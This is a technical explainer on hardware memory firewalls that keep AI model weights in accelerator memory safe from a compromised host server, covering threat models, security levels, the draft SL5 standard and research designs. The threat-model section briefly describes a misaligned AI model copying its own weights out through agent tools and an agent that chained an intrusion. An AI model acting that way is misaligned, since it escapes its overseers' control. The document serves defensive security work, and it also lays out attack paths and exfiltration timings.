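# Hardware memory firewalls between host and accelerator for protecting AI model weights in high-bandwidth memory

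## Where model weights sit in an AI server and who can read them

A hardware memory firewall is access-control circuitry on an AI accelerator, the chip (such as a GPU, TPU or NPU) that does an AI model's arithmetic. It sits between the accelerator's own memory and everything outside the chip, and it allows or refuses each attempt to read or write that memory. The accelerator holds the rules, and the server's main processor cannot change them. The firewall is meant to stop someone who has taken over the rest of the server from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. "Memory firewall" is a loose name for what *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls "device-controlled memory isolation".

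Weights are worth this trouble because they hold the results of expensive training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief must know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, pointed out that the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

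### From storage to high-bandwidth memory

An AI server contains two kinds of computer. The host is an ordinary processor with its own memory, operating system and drivers. The accelerators, often eight of them, are each connected to the host by PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for expansion cards. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory mounted in the same package as the chip.

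The weights begin as files on a storage system, where a careful operator encrypts them. When the operator starts the model, the host fetches the encrypted files over the network into its memory. A loader program then obtains the key and decrypts them. Anthropic has described a design of this kind in which a small loader accepts encrypted data, decrypts it and sends it to the accelerator, then makes calls to the accelerator and returns encrypted results.

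Once decrypted, the weights in an ordinary server remain in plaintext in host memory, on the PCIe link, and in HBM. The accelerator's compute cores then load them from HBM into on-chip caches and registers for every token the model produces. The cores cannot avoid this step because their multipliers can only operate on the actual numbers.

These exposures differ in length. The transfer across the link takes seconds, and the loader can then wipe its copy from host memory. The copy in HBM stays for as long as the model runs, which may be weeks. Cryptography alone can protect the weights in host memory and on the link. Thiergart and colleagues want data to arrive encrypted from its origin, pass through the host as ciphertext, and become readable only inside the accelerator. On most chips, the weights would still be readable in HBM, and the host has traditionally had full access to the device.

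### How the host reaches the accelerator's memory

The accelerator descends from the graphics card, a peripheral that the host processor controlled, and the host's software still manages it that way. The driver, the part of the operating system that manages the accelerator, allocates its memory, loads kernels (the programs that run on it, such as one matrix multiplication) and queues the work. Cloud servers usually also run a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. The customer controls a virtual machine, while the cloud company controls the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

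Two mechanisms carry data between this software and HBM.

One way to read an accelerator's memory from outside is through a memory-mapped window. When the server starts, each PCIe device requests ranges of addresses, and the host assigns them. Part or all of the accelerator's memory then appears at those addresses, where software with sufficient privileges can read it with the same instructions it uses for any other memory. Other devices on the PCIe network can also read it if the host's configuration permits it, so a network card can fetch data from HBM without the data passing through the processor.

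The other is direct memory access (DMA), in which a device copies blocks of data by itself. The driver queues a command that specifies how much data to copy, its address in HBM, and the destination address in host memory. A copy engine on the accelerator then copies the data. The operator has a legitimate need for this function, because training runs use it to save their weights to storage at intervals.

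Most servers have an IOMMU, a host-side unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach by DMA, so that a faulty or malicious card cannot overwrite the operating system. It does not protect HBM from a hostile host, because it only restricts the device's access to host memory, and the host itself writes the tables that set those limits.

Whoever controls an ordinary host can therefore usually control HBM. An intruder with administrator rights can load an altered driver that reads HBM through the window or orders a DMA copy. The driver can also submit a kernel that writes the weights into a shared buffer. None of this requires a flaw in the accelerator, because the accelerator is designed to carry out valid instructions from the host.

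Hardware designers have already dealt with part of this problem on the processor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area whose code and data the rest of the system cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual design, in which an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only for computation. The data therefore stays confidential even if someone has compromised the operating system. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, so the hypervisor cannot read its memory.

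However, a processor's TEE does not cover an accelerator connected over PCIe unless the accelerator has matching protections of its own. In a whitepaper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs therefore distinguish two designs, one with native support inside the accelerator and one that bridges from an enclave on the processor to an accelerator without such support. Anthropic explored its small loader because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing.

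Two more components let an outsider check any of this. The root of trust is a small block on the chip that holds the device's identity keys, which the manufacturer burns in, and that checks the firmware as the device starts. Attestation is the signed statement that results. The chip records measurements of the firmware it has loaded, signs them with a key that the host cannot reach, and sends them to whoever is about to release the weights. That party can verify the signature without believing anything the host reports. (RAND's guide uses "attestation" much more broadly, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance as well. A device's attestation covers only what the device is and what it is running.)

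### Three seconds

The speed of an ordinary PCIe link leaves very little time to catch a theft in progress. A link that carries 64 GB/s, roughly what sixteen lanes of fifth-generation PCIe move in one direction, can read all 192 GB of an accelerator's HBM in 192 ÷ 64 = 3 seconds. Overhead slows this somewhat, but even at 50 GB/s the copy takes less than four seconds. A monitoring system that takes a minute to raise an alarm would raise it well after the copy had finished.

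Large models do not fit on one such chip. A model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 TB, so it needs at least six accelerators with 192 GB of HBM each. In practice it needs more, because HBM also holds working data. Splitting the model does not slow the attacker down if each accelerator has its own link, because all six can send their shares of about 167 GB at once, in 2.6 seconds. The host needs space to store the terabyte, and the attacker must then send the copy out of the building. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, that takes a little over 13 minutes, which is one reason the draft SL5 standard also caps outbound traffic from the Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the weights.

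Splitting a model across accelerators creates more paths through which an attacker could reach its weights. Six chips that share one model continually exchange intermediate results while processing a query, and in training they exchange updates to the weights and sometimes the weights themselves. They use dedicated links for speed, and many designs let one accelerator read another's HBM directly. A firewall that guarded only the PCIe side would leave these links open to anyone who could tap the cable or pass off a rogue device as another accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators to encrypt all traffic between them and to authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host to verify their identities. The groups of linked accelerators are also getting bigger. AMD's Helios rack holds 31 TB of HBM, according to VentureBeat, enough for thirty-one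 copies of the trillion-parameter model or for one model many times its size.

### Who might try to read the weights

The simplest adversary is the remote intruder, who starts with no access and uses software flaws or stolen credentials to take control of a host. RAND counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities reported over a decade with a severity score of 9 or higher out of 10, a class that often lets an outsider take over a system. The best-funded attackers also know of flaws that nobody has reported. A memory firewall fits this case best because it is designed for a host that the intruder already controls.

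A malicious administrator doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because the job already provides the necessary privileges. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a serious source of risk, but they disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested building narrower interfaces to the weights, so that the number of people with access matters less. A firewall has a similar effect because it lets administrators manage the host without being able to read HBM.

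The cloud operator is an insider with wider access, since it controls the hypervisor, the host's firmware and the building. This is a practical concern for a developer that rents its computing power. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and ran its models on three families of chip, each with a different security architecture. It concludes that the weights are only as well protected as they are on the weakest of those chips or sites. Protection from the operator can also serve customers. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if the weights are decrypted only inside the boundary that shields users' queries, a thief has to break the same protections to get either.

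A state attacker may use all of these routes, including bribing staff and placing a job candidate, and may also gain physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues use the benchmark of an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. A memory firewall checks requests that arrive at the chip's interfaces. It cannot stop an attacker who probes the memory's wiring or alters a circuit at the factory, so physical attacks require separate defences.

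The last adversary is an AI system acting against its operators. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a distinct form of insider threat, but version 0.1 of their standard contains no measures specific to it, reasoning that defences against states largely cover it. That reasoning seems sound for the firewall. A running model receives and emits tokens without direct access to its own weights, so to copy itself it would have to act through tools, for instance as a coding agent with rights on the host. Its read request would then look like any other intruder's. According to a 2026 item on SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Spanish regulators reported that an AI agent had chained together a login, the discovery of a vulnerability and access to personal data. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart expected containment to buy time, but not to hold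 a superintelligent system indefinitely.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a system needs depends on which of these adversaries the operator wants to stop. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand, and most of the discussion now uses this scale. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

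| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Some of the measures RAND adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Best-effort encryption in storage, access control |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Keys in a key management system, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing when available, hardware limits on output rate |
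| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware |

The case for a memory firewall begins at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software assurances at critical junctions and wants the decisive security assumptions built into hardware. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that confidential computing was the strategic next step, but RAND judged the technology not ready for production in mid-2024. The upper half of the scale is based on informed judgement rather than measurement, and the experts agreed much less about it as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would ever be a significant hurdle for a top-category operation.

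RAND also stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that operators could build with proven technologies if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The design is for serving trained models in purpose-built facilities, and RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. SL5 is harder to reach for a laboratory that changes its code every day. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 controls that an organisation could put in place within six to twelve months. The closest thing to a public figure for developers' current security levels is Thiergart's informal estimate of May 2025, which put most frontier laboratories between SL2 and SL3. That estimate is well over a year old and rests on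 her own impressions.

### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that set out in March 2025 to make SL5, the top security level, attainable. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it through *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* project at the Institute for Security and Technology, which brings together staff from AI laboratories, data center operators, chip providers and government. Its stated aim is to give laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within about six months of deciding to.

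Its standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. It is not binding, and the contributors named in its acknowledgements, including security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, do not necessarily endorse all of it. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, that keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for AI. The draft deliberately covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, because an organisation that waits until it needs them will be years too late.

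The firewall appears in it under control SC-49, hardware-enforced separation. The catalogue's text requires such separation between security domains but does not specify the domains. The Task Force specifies them as the accelerator's secure execution environment and the host. The accelerator must block the host from accessing memory regions that hold sensitive data, through DMA or any other mechanism, and must control that configuration itself. These requirements set a goal but fall far short of a specification. For example, they do not define what the circuitry compares or who may change its rules. An appendix lists as an open question whether accelerators that meet the SL5 requirements will be available in time.

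*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a broader document from the US standards agency NIST, analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centers and gives basic recommendations. It was released as a public draft in July, with comments open until September 25, 2026. It is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications have been incorporated into procurement rules and contracts.

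### What "zero trust" means here

In network security, "zero trust" means that a system checks every request and does not trust a request because it comes from inside the network. RAND uses the term in that sense. For an accelerator, the term has a narrower meaning, which is that the accelerator gives the host no access on the basis of its position or privileges. The host is in the same server, connected to the accelerator over PCIe, and sets it up at startup. On an ordinary accelerator, the privileges of the host's driver, operating-system kernel and hypervisor extend to HBM without further checks. With a memory firewall, a read request from the hypervisor succeeds only if the accelerator's own rules permit it.

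The host can still cut the electricity or stop sending work, so a memory firewall protects the secrecy of the weights but does little for the availability of the model. Zero trust in this sense removes the host from the trusted computing base, which is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. That base still includes the accelerator's circuits, its firmware and the manufacturer that signs the firmware. A product can have strong confidential computing and still not meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues give NVIDIA's Blackwell generation as their example, because its memory isolation depends on a TEE in the host's processor and is not controlled by the accelerator alone.

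## Specifying the memory firewall: what it checks and who may change its rules

Control SC-49 of the draft SL5 standard requires an accelerator to keep the host out of its sensitive memory, under rules that even a fully privileged host cannot override. A specification that designers can build from and buyers can test against has to add details that Thiergart and colleagues leave open, such as which paths besides DMA the accelerator must block and what happens to the rules when the chip restarts.

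A more testable version might require that no request from outside the accelerator returns or changes the contents of any HBM page (a fixed-size block of memory) that the accelerator has marked as protected. It would also require that no action by the host removes the mark unless the accelerator has first erased the contents. This exception lets the operator restart a crashed accelerator and give its memory to another job.

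### The paths into HBM

A firewall that leaves even one path uncovered protects very little, because an attacker will use that path. The table lists the paths a specification should name.

| Path | How the weights could leave | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-mapped window | Host software reads HBM at ordinary addresses | A check on every access, and on the registers that configure the window |
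| Copy engine | The host queues a copy from HBM to its own memory | No plaintext copies from protected pages on the host's orders |
| Peer device | A network card or another accelerator reads HBM directly | The same check on PCIe and on every dedicated link |
| Debug port | Equipment on the chip's test pins reads its memory | Permanent shutdown in production, or erasure before the port opens |
| Management controller | The server's maintenance processor reconfigures the accelerator | A short list of permitted commands, such as reset |
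| Error and crash dumps | The driver collects memory contents after a fault | Raw records stay in protected memory, and only encrypted copies leave |

The best public evidence on the memory-mapped window comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. The H100 has a confidential-computing mode that switches on a firewall. With the mode off, a host administrator can read and change the accelerator's control registers, which hold the chip's settings, as freely as its memory. The researchers read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, to see what the firewall hides. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned nonzero values.

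Those 1,042 locations are not necessarily a leak, since some registers have to stay visible for the operator to manage the device. But NVIDIA has not published what these locations do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. The scan also only read the registers, so it did not show which ones the host can still write. A writable register could do more harm than a readable one if it affects the firewall's settings. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of every register the host can read or write in protected mode, with a reason for each.

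Copy engines are harder to handle because their requests come from inside the chip. If the firewall trusts everything on the chip, the host can order a copy engine to fetch the weights. The H100 encrypts whatever a copy engine moves from protected to unprotected memory, so the host receives ciphertext. Gu and colleagues also report that a compute engine that has accessed the protected region can no longer access memory outside it, and that an attempt to do so causes a fault.

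The hardware must check peer devices' memory access on each link they can use. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, which cover the H100's chip generation, list one firewall on PCIe and another on NVLink, NVIDIA's link between accelerators.

Factory engineers use debug ports to stop a new chip and inspect its internal state. Manufacturers usually close these ports before sale by blowing a fuse on the chip, but may want to reopen them when a customer returns a faulty part. A specification can permit this if the chip first erases its memory and keys. Debugging modes in software need similar treatment, and the chip's attestation report should show whether one is active.

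The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's board that lets operators restart the machine or update its firmware even when the host is off. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may control it, reflash the accelerator's firmware, or move the accelerator between virtual machines. The Hopper slides show the controller connected over SMBus, a slow management bus, with limited access to functions such as reset. At one megabit per second, near the top speed of such a bus, copying 192 GB would take almost 18 days, which is possible if a model runs for weeks. The greater danger is probably that the controller could change a setting that opens one of the fast paths.

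Fault records are easy to overlook because engineers think of them as diagnostics. When a program on the accelerator touches an invalid address, the hardware records the fault, and the driver on an ordinary system reads the record. On the H100 in protected mode, the hardware keeps this record inside the protected region, and firmware on the chip encrypts each entry and copies it to a buffer that the driver can read. Gu and colleagues found that the pointer showing how full the buffer was remained exposed, which might reveal when faults occur but not what the memory contains.

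Accelerators also hold weights outside HBM. Many chips keep the data they are working on in a scratchpad, a small fast memory next to the arithmetic units. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that let an attacker extract data about a running model from this local memory. The paper's own design is for phone chips that run trusted and untrusted tasks side by side. A data center can avoid much of the problem by giving each accelerator to one model at a time and clearing the scratchpads between models, but the specification still has to include scratchpads in the protected memory.

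### How the firewall checks a request

Suppose an attacker who controls the hypervisor tries to read 64 bytes of the weights through the memory-mapped window. The bytes begin exactly 100 GiB into HBM, and the firewall divides HBM into 2 MiB pages.

1. The circuitry at the PCIe interface labels the request as coming from outside. The label has to depend on the physical port through which the request arrived, since an attacker could forge any field that the sender fills in. A command to a copy engine needs the label of whoever queued it.
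2. The accelerator converts the window address into a physical HBM address. The check must use this physical address, because the host's driver may control the tables that translate other kinds of address.
3. The firewall divides the physical address by the page size to get the page number, here 100 GiB ÷ 2 MiB = 51,200. It then looks up that page in the ownership table. With two bits per page, each byte of the table covers four pages, so the entry begins at byte 12,800.
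4. One bit permits reads from outside and the other permits writes. Both are zero for a page of weights, so the firewall refuses. If a request touches more than one page, every page must permit it.
5. The firewall returns zeros or an error, discards the data if the memory has already supplied it, and records the source, the address and the type of request.

A write goes through the same steps as a read, except that the firewall must finish the check before the memory changes. To save time, the firewall can start a read before the check finishes and discard the result if the check fails. The specification should require the firewall to block unauthorized writes as well as reads, even though the goal is to keep the weights secret, because an attacker who can alter the programs in HBM could make them send the weights out.

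The log needs more care than on an ordinary server, where the hardware reports violations to the operating system, because here an attacker may control the operating system. The firewall should keep its log in protected memory, and the accelerator should sign it before the host forwards it to a monitoring system elsewhere. An attacker could also trigger millions of harmless refusals to push an important entry out of the log. Keeping the earliest entries and a running count would make this harder.

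### The size of the table, and a design that faces the other way

The size of the ownership table depends mostly on the page size. With 2 MiB pages, a table covering 192 GiB of HBM needs 98,304 entries. At two bits each, they take up 24 KiB, which would fit in a small on-chip memory. With 4 KiB pages, the common minimum on processors, the same HBM needs 50,331,648 entries, which take up 12 MiB. A designer would probably keep a table of that size in HBM, mark the pages that hold it as protected, and add a small on-chip cache for recent entries.

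Larger pages waste some memory, because even a tiny buffer that the host may read takes up 2 MiB. A thousand such buffers would occupy just under 2 GiB, or about 1% of the HBM. That seems acceptable for a table that can always stay on the chip. However, two bits per page can only give the host and all peer accelerators the same rights. If the host and seven peers each need different rights, the simplest solution is eight tables, which together take 192 KiB.

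The idea of a flat table with two bits per page comes from *Border Control* (Olson, Power and colleagues, 2015). That paper addresses the opposite problem, protecting a host from an accelerator that might be faulty or malicious, for instance because another company designed it. The hardware sits between the accelerator and the host's memory and checks the physical address of every request against a table with one read bit and one write bit per 4 KiB page. All bits start at zero, so the accelerator has no access until somebody grants it. A host with 16 GB of memory needs a 1 MB table per accelerator, about 0.006% of its memory. In simulations of a demanding GPU, the check slowed programs by 0.15% on average with an 8 KB cache.

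An IOMMU also protects the host from the accelerator, but it can leave a gap that Border Control was meant to close. Some accelerators save time by storing physical addresses that the IOMMU has translated and reusing them. The IOMMU treats requests that use these stored addresses as already translated and does not check them. Sending every request through the IOMMU for translation would close the gap, but the accelerator would have to give up some of the caches that make it fast. Olson and colleagues instead separate translation from permission. Their table records only whether the accelerator may use a physical page, not which program's address corresponds to it, so each page needs two bits rather than the 64 of a normal page-table entry.

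Much of this carries over to a memory firewall, including the flat table, the initial zeros and the check on physical addresses, but the control of the table does not. Border Control trusts the host's operating system, which tells the hardware where the table is. Whenever the host translates an address for the accelerator, the hardware adds the matching permission to the table. If the accelerator breaks a rule, the hardware notifies the operating system. If a designer reused these parts to guard HBM, a hostile host could point the hardware to a table of its own, open pages by editing its address mappings, or suppress the notifications.

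More recent research, like Border Control, still protects the host's memory from the accelerator. In *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) check an accelerator's requests against the exact bounds of each data object instead of whole pages, which reduces performance by 1.4% on average. They also assume that the operating-system kernel and the driver are trustworthy. A vendor that advertises an IOMMU or "DMA protection" is therefore usually describing protection for the host's memory, and the buyer still has to ask what protects HBM from the host.

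### Who may write the table

*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed public research design from Dresden that addresses who controls the firewall. It divides a chip into tiles, each of which contains a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A small hardware unit at the edge of each tile controls all traffic in and out. Because this unit is outside the core, software on one tile, even the operating-system kernel, cannot switch off the protection of another.

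Each unit has 16 registers, each of which holds the address range of a protected region and the identity of the tile that owns it. The unit compares the address range of each incoming request with these registers. If the request overlaps any protected regions, the unit allows it only if the requesting tile owns at least one of them. This rule lets two tiles share a region. A designer who copies this rule should make sure that a single request cannot span two regions with different owners, because owning one might then give a tile access to both.

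Another register records which tile manages the regions and contains a lock bit. The bit is off when the chip starts. Once startup software turns it on, only the manager tile can write to the region registers or to the manager register itself. In the prototype, the root of trust makes itself the manager of every tile before it starts the operating-system kernel, because a host that ran first could make itself the manager.

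The lock stops others from changing the rules, but the manager still can. Asmussen and colleagues therefore add a rule in the root of trust's firmware that lets an owner close a region, after which the root of trust will not add anyone else to it. Someone who checks the chip remotely should accept its report only if every protected region is closed. A party about to release model weights would want the same assurance, since otherwise the host could arrange to share the region after the weights had arrived.

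The host's driver still needs some influence over memory, because it has to set up buffers for queries and results. TeeM3's procedure for configuring communication channels might also work here. The operating-system kernel writes the new settings, and the hardware freezes the channel. The protected program then checks the settings and unfreezes the channel only if it accepts them. In a memory firewall, the driver could similarly request that a page become readable from outside, and the accelerator's firmware would allow this only after confirming that the page held no weights.

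A reset that clears the accelerator's registers may leave the weights in memory, because HBM is a type of DRAM and keeps its contents as long as it is powered and refreshed. If cleared registers meant open access, an attacker could restart the accelerator and read the weights. The firewall's permission table should therefore treat zero as no access, as Border Control's does.

TeeM3 lets the operating-system kernel reset a tile at any time, which ends the program running on it but leaves its memory regions protected. To free a region, the kernel must send a request to the root of trust. Each tile has a counter that goes up by one at every reset, and the root of trust compares it with the value it stored when it set up the region. If the counter has not risen, the program may still be running, and the root of trust rejects the request. If it has risen, the root of trust overwrites the memory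 with zeros before it removes the last owner. The counter also prevents another program from taking over the old program's connections, because the hardware accepts a connection only if it carries the current counter value.

The H100 follows a similar order. According to Gu and colleagues, its security processor deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before that memory becomes visible on the system bus. The setting that turns protected mode on or off takes effect only after a reset, so a host that switches the protection off should find the memory empty. Skipping the wipe would save little time, since overwriting 192 GB at an HBM bandwidth of 5 TB/s takes about 0.04 seconds.

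It is less clear which part of the H100 creates the protected region. NVIDIA named one security processor in its patents, its engineers named another in a talk, and the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for someone who trusts the whole chip, but a reviewer who wants to examine all the code that can write the table needs to know which processor runs it.

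### Regions or pages, and where to put the check

A designer can store the rules as a few regions or as a table of pages. Region registers are quick to read, but the hardware has to compare each request with all of them, and doing this in parallel takes chip area and power. Cheng and colleagues note that such checkers may be limited to fewer than 20 regions, and possibly only a few. TeeM3 also restricts each region to a power-of-two size, which keeps the comparison simple.

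These limits matter less for model weights than for a general-purpose computer. The one-trillion-parameter model split across six accelerators puts about 167 GB on each, which fits into 156 GiB. A designer can cover that with regions of 128, 16, 8 and 4 GiB, using four of TeeM3's sixteen registers. A server that runs one model for weeks could use such regions, and a reviewer could check their settings by eye. Pages work better when the driver scatters data across HBM or several customers share a chip. A table with 2 MiB pages takes only 24 KiB, so a vendor that wants to serve both markets has little reason to leave it out.

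Where to put the check is a harder choice. A check at the edge of the chip covers only the traffic that arrives over PCIe and the other links. If each request carries 64 bytes, a PCIe link at 64 GB/s brings one billion requests a second. A check at the memory controller, the circuit through which all HBM traffic passes, also covers requests from copy engines and compute cores. But at 5 TB/s, it would have to handle about 78 billion 64-byte requests a second, and each request would have to keep its source label all the way across the chip.

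Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that a deeper check may not have to be slow. They report that checking an AI accelerator's memory accesses with an IOMMU can reduce its performance by 15% to 20%, partly because of the many address translations the hardware has to look up. AI programs move data in large regular blocks, so Feng and colleagues check each block instead of each small access. In their prototype, this brought the slowdown close to zero and required less than 1% more hardware. They tested it on a small open-source accelerator, and it still needs to be tested at HBM bandwidth.

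TeeM3 checks requests next to the memory, so a program needs to trust only its own tile, the memory's unit, the network between them and the root of trust. In the system TeeM3 builds on, the unit next to the requester enforced the rules and the operating-system kernel configured that unit, so every program had to trust the kernel. The H100's combination of edge checks and engine restrictions is probably easier to add to an existing accelerator design. For a new design, a check at the memory controller is safer because it also catches requests from an engine that the designers forgot to restrict.

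Asmussen and colleagues built TeeM3 on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for testing, and measured how much its protection slowed programs. When programs accessed DRAM as heavily as possible, the slowdown stayed below 1.5% even with all 16 regions in use, because the hardware checks a read while it waits for the memory to respond. Accesses to on-chip scratchpad memory slowed by up to 20% because they take a single cycle and have no such wait. A database showed no measurable slowdown, and three tests that sent data through encryption and hashing accelerators slowed by less than 5%, mostly during setup.

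According to the paper, the extra hardware increased each control unit from 20,700 to 25,500 logic elements and from 7,200 to 9,800 flip-flops, the cells that store single bits. These are increases of 23% and 36%. The paper reports about 19% and 27%, apparently because it calculates the additions as shares of the enlarged unit. The enlarged unit is still small compared with a modern processor core, let alone a data-center accelerator.

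These measurements support the claim that a check outside the core can add little overhead, but they come from a system very unlike an AI server. TeeM3 targets devices such as industrial robots and cars, and the prototype ran at 80 to 100 MHz with ordinary DDR4 memory. The accelerator tests also excluded the time needed to wipe memory. The DRAM result is more relevant to HBM because both have a delay during which the check can run, but it does not show how the same circuit would perform with thousands of times as much traffic. TeeM3 treats memory encryption as optional and does not defend against physical attacks without it.

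### Why the firmware counts as part of the firewall

Designers also have to decide how much of the firewall to build as fixed circuits. The comparison belongs in fixed circuits because it has to run on every request and nobody should be able to change it. But rules about when to close a region or release its memory have exceptions, and TeeM3's designers put them in firmware because they thought a hardware version would be too complex and inflexible. Firmware can also be repaired after the chip has shipped.

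However, anyone who controls this firmware controls the firewall. A flawed or altered version could mark all of HBM as open to the host, and the comparison circuits would then correctly allow every read. The firmware that can write the table is therefore as much a part of the trusted computing base as the circuits are, and it should be small enough to review. The root of trust in TeeM3 has 1,824 lines of its own code but comes to about 63,000 machine instructions with its libraries, so a reviewer who read only its own code would miss most of what runs.

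Control SI-7(10) of the SL5 draft covers the integrity of this code. It requires the accelerator to use keys built into the hardware to check that the manufacturer signed the firmware, and to reject any firmware that fails this check, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues explain that an attacker who can modify the firmware can disable memory isolation, attestation and the encrypted data paths.

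The H100 shows how a chip can accept firmware from an untrusted host. The driver places the firmware images in unprotected system memory and passes their location to a security processor on the GPU. The security processor copies the first image, verifies its signature and only then runs it. That image copies the next one into the GPU's memory and verifies it in turn. Each image must be copied before it is verified because an attacker could otherwise replace it in the host's memory after the check and before it ran.

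A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain mistakes. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could install it and exploit the flaw. The guidance for SI-7(10) does not mention this attack. A specification should add a hardware version counter that can only go up, so that the chip refuses firmware older than the last approved release. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key, or forces the manufacturer to use it, can also produce firmware that opens the table. Operators can limit this risk by keeping their own list of firmware versions they have reviewed and withholding the weights from any accelerator whose attestation report does not match the list. The report is based on the startup measurements that SI-7(9) requires.

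That comparison is only useful if the host cannot forge the report. Control SC-28(3) therefore requires a dedicated secure element, a protected part of the accelerator that stores the keys for attestation and encrypted data and that the host must not be able to access. If the host could read the attestation key, it could imitate a healthy accelerator in software and receive the weights directly, without attacking the firewall. The H100 also ties its attestation key to its firmware. It derives the key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of the firmware, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the approved version.

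The report should also cover the firewall's current rules. Firmware measurements identify the code that sets up the table, but that code may allow several configurations, some of them unsafe for weights. TeeM3's signed report includes the state of its control units, with all their protected regions. A memory firewall with a 24 KiB table could report a hash of the table (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit does), as long as the firmware locks the table before computing the hash.

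## Loading, running and removing a model behind the firewall

The weights have to reach the accelerator through the host, so the host needs access to some of the accelerator's memory while a model loads. The firewall's rules must therefore change as the model is loaded, run and removed. Even if every rule is correct, the weights can leak if the accelerator changes the rules in the wrong order.

### The procedure in order

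The one-trillion-parameter model is split across six accelerators, each holding about 167 GB of weights. The owner of the weights goes through these steps with each accelerator.

1. The accelerator sends a signed attestation report. The owner checks the signature and compares the firmware and firewall settings with a list of approved values.
2. The owner and the accelerator agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties derive the same key from messages an eavesdropper can read. The host relays the messages but cannot compute the key.
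3. The owner encrypts the weights and the kernels that will process them. The host passes the ciphertext to the accelerator.
4. The accelerator revokes the host's access to the memory that will hold the plaintext, and waits until the change has taken effect.
5. The accelerator decrypts the weights and kernels and checks that nobody has altered them.
6. The host delivers an encrypted query. The accelerator closes the input buffer, decrypts the query and runs the model.
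7. The accelerator encrypts the result while the output buffer is still closed, then opens that buffer so that the host can collect the ciphertext. It overwrites the old query before it reopens the input buffer.
8. When the operator removes the model, the accelerator stops all work, overwrites the weights and working data, and deletes the keys. Only then does it return the memory to the host.

Three research prototypes carry out most of this procedure without requiring a trusted host. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes ITX, a set of security extensions that Microsoft and Graphcore researchers built into a Graphcore accelerator. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. *GuardAIn* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025) extends that design on the same chip. It repeats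 Ascend-CC's main inference figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

The key exchange in step 2 needs protection against a host that runs separate exchanges with the owner and the accelerator. Such a host would hold both keys and could decrypt the weights in transit. In ITX, the signed report covers the accelerator's half of the exchange, so the owner can tell that the key belongs to the device that signed the report.

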